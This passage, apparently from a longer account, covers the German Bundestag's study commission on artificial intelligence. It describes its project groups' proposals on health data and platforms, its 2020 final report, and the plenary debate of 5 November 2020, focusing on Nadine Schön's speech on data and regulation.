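Health data could easily have caused the same quarrel, because AI needs large amounts of it and it is among the most private kinds of data. According to its summary for the Bundestag, the project group on health wanted patients to choose whether to release their data for research and how much, and to be able to withdraw permission later. Independent trust centres would anonymise or pseudonymise the data before it went into a national register or a network of registers. The group also wanted the federal government and the states to replace their differing data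 protection rules with uniform ones.

TMF (2019), an association for medical research networks, welcomed the proposals and pressed for quick talks on uniform practice. Bitkom also praised them, but Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom had sat in the project group as one of the Union's experts, so its approval is weak evidence of how outsiders saw them.

### Platforms and the media markets

In the project group on the media, the majority was mainly concerned about the power of large platforms. Social networks and search engines use personal data to choose what people see, and outsiders can hardly check how. In its September 2020 summary for the Bundestag, the project group called for interfaces that would give researchers, journalists and regulators access to the platforms' data. It also wanted a binding limit on the personal data that campaigners may use for political microtargeting, which means showing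 people different political ads based on what is known about them. To protect media diversity, it favoured changes to competition law and, if necessary, a digital tax.

The majority was more sceptical about using AI to police content. It advised strongly against the routine use of upload filters without human control. These programs can recognise a copy of a film or song very reliably, but they cannot determine whether the person uploading it has a licence or is quoting it lawfully. By then the EU had passed its copyright directive, which requires platforms to act against unlicensed uploads. Petra Sitte had warned in 2018 that this reform would come before the commission reported.

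The main text of this summary does not name any parliamentary group as objecting. The disagreement appeared only in the final report, in the Union's dissenting opinion on society and the media markets. Schön signed that opinion, but she did not necessarily share every view on platforms held by Hansjörg Durz or Kemmer, who both sat in the project group.

### Röspel's complaint about games and leaks

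On 19 December 2019, the day the first summaries came out, Röspel publicly criticised other members of the commission. In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Der Mehrwert von KI muss sozial sein* (2019), he said the commission's task was to show that AI could offer more opportunities than risks. He said that unfortunately not all members had always understood it that way, and that this had to change in the coming year. He called the subject too important for "political games and indiscretions".

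"Indiscretions" usually means leaks in German politics, and much of the commission's work took place behind closed doors. Röspel did not name a member, a parliamentary group or a document. What happened is still unclear, and no public reply from the Union or any other parliamentary group is known.

The complaint is therefore poor evidence of a conflict between the SPD and the Union. Röspel was reproaching members who did not want to show that the opportunities outweighed the risks. That does not seem to describe the Union, which had pressed for that emphasis since the coalition's resolution of May 2018. He may also have meant members who used the commission to score points for their parties, which could apply to members of any party.

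Röspel's description of the task is also open to criticism. A commission that sets out to show that the opportunities are greater than the risks has settled part of the question in advance, and the members who wrote dissenting opinions about the risks were doing their job. By 28 October 2020 he was more relaxed about it, saying in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020) that the 38 members had debated, analysed and sometimes argued for two years.

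## The final report and Schön's speech on it

### What the report contains

On 28 October 2020, Daniela Kolbe handed the commission's final report to Wolfgang Schäuble, the president of the Bundestag, as an official photograph shows. Eight days later, Schäuble chaired the plenary debate on the report.

According to the Deutscher Bundestag's verbatim record, the *Stenografischer Bericht* (2020), the commission's deputy chair, Stefan Sauer (CDU), said in that debate that the members had jointly written only 500 of the report's roughly 800 pages. As Schröder and Röspel describe it, the report opens with a summary and an account of the commission's mandate and methods. An overarching part follows, with chapters on data, discrimination and risk, law, ethics, society, the environment, research and pandemics. Each of the six project groups then has its own part.

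The report's central idea is that AI should serve people. In the plenary, Marc Jongen of the AfD read out its statement that AI applications should put people's welfare and dignity first and bring a benefit to society. "Who wouldn't want that?" he asked, adding that everything depended on how one defined the benefit. He was right that the principle is very general, and parties that agreed on little else could all accept it.

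In the ethics chapter, the commission wrote that machines can do more and more, but that this does not make them more responsible, because only a human can bear responsibility. For its ethical framework it used principles from existing AI guidelines. An analysis of 84 such documents had found transparency in 73 of them, justice or fairness in 68, and solidarity in only six. The commission picked out eight principles as especially important, including human autonomy, the common good and freedom from discrimination.

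Mario Brandenburg (FDP) said there were more than 230 recommendations. Many concern work, health data and platforms, where the project groups had already published their main proposals. On the economy, the commission started from a government study in which only five per cent of companies said they used AI and 75 per cent considered it irrelevant to them. The project group proposed an information campaign, a stronger quality label for AI products and a few ambitious "moonshot" projects, such as seamless simultaneous translation. It also described the Germany it hoped for in 2030, with shorter working hours and more equal incomes. Falko Mohrs (SPD) told the plenary that the members had first described the future they wanted and the one they did not, then looked for a way to reach the better one. This approach makes the goals clear but does not show that the recommended measures would achieve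 them.

The commission cited an estimate that training a very large neural network could produce more than 300 tonnes of CO2, about five times as much as a car produces in its lifetime. It wanted developers to disclose how much electricity and material their systems use, and data centres to make better use of their waste heat. It also asked for a study of how much AI could reduce CO2 emissions in energy, industry, farming, housing and transport.

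### How the report treats risk and control

The commission stressed that AI was already subject to many laws, including those on data protection, equal treatment, product safety and liability. It wanted new requirements only for high-risk applications.

The commission was stricter with public authorities. The project group on the state wanted them to classify every machine learning system they use by risk, which would determine how transparent the system has to be. The commission considered learning systems unusable for some decisions for the time being. Under the German constitution, people can challenge any act of the state in court. Where the law leaves an official some discretion, the court has to know the official's reasons, and a neural network does not give reasons that a judge could examine. Full automation is therefore possible only where a statute allows it and the law fixes the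 outcome, for example a benefit due to everyone who meets certain conditions.

Even an AI that only advises officials in effect makes the decision if they nearly always follow its recommendation, and its use may then need its own legal basis. The commission did not know how often officials would dare to disagree with a machine, and called for research into it.

The commission concentrated on "weak" AI, meaning systems for particular tasks that were already in use or realistic within a few years. Loss of control over highly advanced AI was outside its focus. In 2020 its members wrote that no existing system came anywhere near human abilities, that scientists disagreed about how close AI could get, and that such a development was very unlikely in the short or medium term. The dangers they discussed were mainly discrimination, surveillance, political manipulation, job losses and liability for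 damage. When they wrote about control, they meant people's ability to understand, supervise and correct a particular system.

The project group on the state agreed that the international community should outlaw (ächten) autonomous weapons, which can attack targets without a human decision, but disagreed on whether negotiations should aim for a formal ban. The lack of an accepted definition made the discussion harder. Petra Sitte of the Left Party found the wording much too vague. She wanted the commission to demand an immediate ban from the government, and told the plenary that her party wanted no "autonomous Terminator systems". Schröder nevertheless marked ver.di's demand for a ban as fully met.

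### The debate of 5 November 2020

The debate began at nine on a Thursday morning, which Kolbe called parliamentary prime time, and lasted about an hour. Fifteen members spoke, four of them from the Union. They had nothing to vote on because the parliamentary groups had already voted in the commission. Every group had approved the report except the Left Party, which abstained.

This abstention caused the sharpest quarrel of the morning. Sauer, Hansjörg Durz and Marc Biadacz of the Union and Daniela Kluckert of the FDP all criticised it, and members of the Left Party shouted back that they were entitled to their own opinion. Sauer also said that the commission had "lost" the AfD, although Peter Felser had just told the Bundestag that the AfD had voted for the report and added its own opinions.

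Kolbe, who chaired the commission, opened the debate. She addressed the Bundestag's specialists by field, telling health politicians about the proposals on health data and labour politicians about those on co-determination, and urged them all to read the report. She said that AI that was useful, worked well and deserved trust could also become a selling point for the economy. She expected the Bundestag to work together to carry out the recommendations quickly.

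Felser, who spoke next, was gloomier. He said Germans used American computers, search engines and social networks, and sent their data through Chinese network equipment. He argued that unless Europe built competitive hardware and software of its own, it would remain a "digital colony" and would gain little from the opportunities in the report.

### Schön's speech

Schön spoke third, as she had in 2018. She has no known press statement on the report, so this speech is the main record of her views on it.

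Schön began by citing survey results. She said that about half of the people questioned had been optimistic about AI and about half very sceptical when the Bundestag set up the commission. By the time of the speech, two out of three wanted to use AI's opportunities in areas such as transport, health and public administration. She did not name the survey, but Bitkom (2020) had given the same two-thirds figure a week earlier in its statement on the report, so both probably used the same source.

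Schön said it would be presumptuous to credit the commission alone with this change, but she believed that parliament's work on AI had strongly influenced whether people saw the technology as an opportunity or a threat. She offered no evidence for this, and other speakers gave reasons to doubt it. Few people could follow the commission's work, so it is unlikely to have changed many minds. Sitte complained that the majority had kept the public out for at least a year and a half. Anna Christmann of the Greens said online participation had come far too late. Brandenburg also wanted more of it, and joked that two years of talk about high tech had produced 800 pages of low tech, namely paper. Even Sauer thought people knew too little about the AI they already used.

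Schön spent much of the speech giving thanks. She praised the experts for many hours of hard work alongside their own jobs, and said that "we" had taken care to choose people from a wide range of subjects. She thanked the members of parliament for taking time to think about fundamental questions, and the staff for their part in the text. She also thanked "our" lead member, Ronja Kemmer, and announced that the chair of the parliamentary group had made Kemmer its commissioner for AI. Kolbe had also called Kemmer the lead member a few minutes earlier, which confirms that Kemmer led for the Union in the commission. Kolbe mentioned that Kemmer had just gone on maternity leave, which is probably why she did not speak.

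Schön then said that the Union wanted an approach that started from the opportunities. The European Union had proposed an "ecosystem of excellence" and an "ecosystem of trust" for AI. The Union also wanted an "ecosystem of agility", with spaces for experiments.

#### Data

Schön was most specific about data. She said Germany should move from Datensparsamkeit, collecting as little personal data as possible, to Datensorgfalt, handling data carefully. Companies and researchers would get access to data through shared pools and data trustees, independent bodies that manage data for others. In her view, this would protect personal rights while meeting the need of business and society to use AI. She said the Union had argued for this approach in its dissenting opinion. She had signed the dissenting opinion on data and AI law, which very likely included it.

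The case for the change is that learning systems need a lot of data, and people often discover a good use for data only after collecting it. But the older principle gives a protection that care cannot fully replace, because uncollected data cannot be stolen or misused. Schön did not say what a company would have to do to count as careful, or who would check.

Elvan Korkmaz-Emre of the SPD attacked this position later in the debate, without naming Schön or the Union. She said she had been astonished to read dissenting opinions in favour of removing data minimisation or purpose limitation, the rule that organisations may use personal data only for the purpose they collected it for. Both are principles of the GDPR, which, she said, "does not protect data, it protects people". Danyal Bayaz of the Greens raised a problem that relaxing data protection would do little to solve. Public authorities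 kept their data in incomplete and incompatible forms, so the government was making economic policy in the pandemic with insolvency figures more than six months old and some tax data from 2014.

#### Regulation

Schön opposed fine distinctions between risk classes in AI regulation and wanted the specific context of use to be decisive. She said that not every AI was the same and that much depended on where people used it. She therefore wanted rules to reduce the risks of each use while leaving room for its opportunities.

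The SPD wanted several levels of regulation. René Röspel appealed to the precautionary principle, which calls for action against a serious risk before anyone has proved the harm. Korkmaz-Emre explained the SPD's dissenting opinion, which held that lawmakers should set requirements only after assessing what an application could do to individuals and society. She said an Instagram filter and an autonomous weapon obviously needed different treatment. To avoid hasty rules, she wanted to work towards the right level of regulation step by step, using evidence from those who deploy the systems. They would have to disclose that they use them. Sitte also wanted stricter rules as the risk increased, and said the commission should have worked on this more thoroughly.

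Korkmaz-Emre's examples were all about where and how people use AI, which is what Schön meant by context, so the two coalition partners differed mainly over whether to sort these uses into levels in advance. With levels, a company knows early on what it has to do, and the law treats similar risks alike in different industries. Rules for each context can fit a hospital or a bank better, but lawmakers have to write more of them, and they may not cover a new use. Schön did not say how she would deal with such gaps. The FDP was the opposition party closest to her position. Brandenburg compared regulating AI in advance to a runner in last place demanding a speed limit for the others.

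#### What she asked for, and what had changed since 2018

Schön closed by urging the Bundestag to use AI for sustainability and for social and economic purposes, and to make "AI made in Europe" the continent's distinguishing feature. She said the report was a good basis and that the Union would draw on it for ideas for future policy. She made no direct demands of the government and set no deadline, which is unsurprising for a deputy chair of the largest governing group. Others were more demanding. Kluckert, for instance, wanted every ministry to choose ten AI applications, put them out to tender and introduce them.

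In her 2020 speech, Schön said more about law and less about values than she had in 2018. In the earlier speech she had said nothing specific about data law and had concentrated on the United States and China, ethical standards and the principle that humans must decide where to use AI. This time she mentioned neither country, even though Felser had just spoken about dependence on both. She also did not return to the principle of human decision or to the changing world of work, the subject that had provoked Martin Hebner's heckling. Röspel spoke mostly about jobs, and said the SPD's concern was what happened to the ten forklift drivers a robot replaced, even if twenty new jobs appeared elsewhere. Schön still wanted AI to be developed in line with European values, but she now presented this as a selling point.

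This time nobody interrupted Schön, and no later speaker answered her by name. According to the Bundestag record, the SPD, the Greens and Brandenburg applauded when she thanked the experts, but only the Union applauded when she set out its position on data and regulation.

### Reception

Most of the early reactions were friendly. According to the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Gerlach zu Enquete-Kommission „Künstliche Intelligenz“* (2020), Bavaria's digital minister, Judith Gerlach, welcomed the results on the day of the handover, citing "gigantic" opportunities from self-driving cars to medical diagnosis, but also called for clear rules. In a press release for the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, Röspel listed what his party had achieved, including recommendations for more research on the labour market and stronger co-determination. He also hoped the commission had brought a more matter-of-fact tone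 to a subject that frightens many people.

Bitkom called the report a mammoth work and a lasting work of reference. The association's president, Achim Berg, held policy views close to Schön's. He wanted to replace data minimisation with the availability of data and "data sovereignty", and said that data was too valuable to leave unused. But he went further than Schön on regulation, rejecting a separate AI law altogether. For high-risk uses, he wanted lawmakers to build on each sector's existing rules and authorities. The similarity is not very surprising, since Bitkom's Susanne Dehmel was one of the Union's experts, but it does not show who influenced whom.

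Hoffmann, writing in the weekly *Jungle World*, was much more critical. He wrote that the commission had found no convincing answers on AI in journalism and that none of its project groups had developed concrete measures. The members had been unable to agree on an "algorithm TÜV", an inspection body named after Germany's technical testing organisations, which the SPD wanted to protect against discrimination in credit decisions and job applications. They had also suggested a digital tax without explaining what it should look like. In a press release that Hoffmann quotes, Sitte justified the Left Party's abstention by saying that the report defined Europe's development of AI only in competition with the United States and China.

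Hoffmann is right about the tax, but goes too far in saying there were no concrete measures. Compulsory risk classification for the state's learning systems and a say for works councils throughout the life of an AI system are both concrete. But many other recommendations are only to examine, promote or research something, and a government can follow those without changing much.

### Early uptake

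Durz told the plenary that the coalition of the Union and the SPD was already acting on the report, and gave two examples. The coalition wanted to add a research clause to the Network Enforcement Act, Germany's law on illegal content in social networks, because researchers could not properly study how platforms shape opinion without access to their data. It was also reforming competition law to limit the power of the large technology companies, which Durz hoped to finish by Christmas.

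The research clause matches what the study commission had asked for in its work on the media. The commission had less influence on the competition reform. A separate expert commission on competition law had proposed extensive changes in September 2019, as the report acknowledges, three months before the study commission published its first results. The coalition might well have carried out that reform without the study commission.
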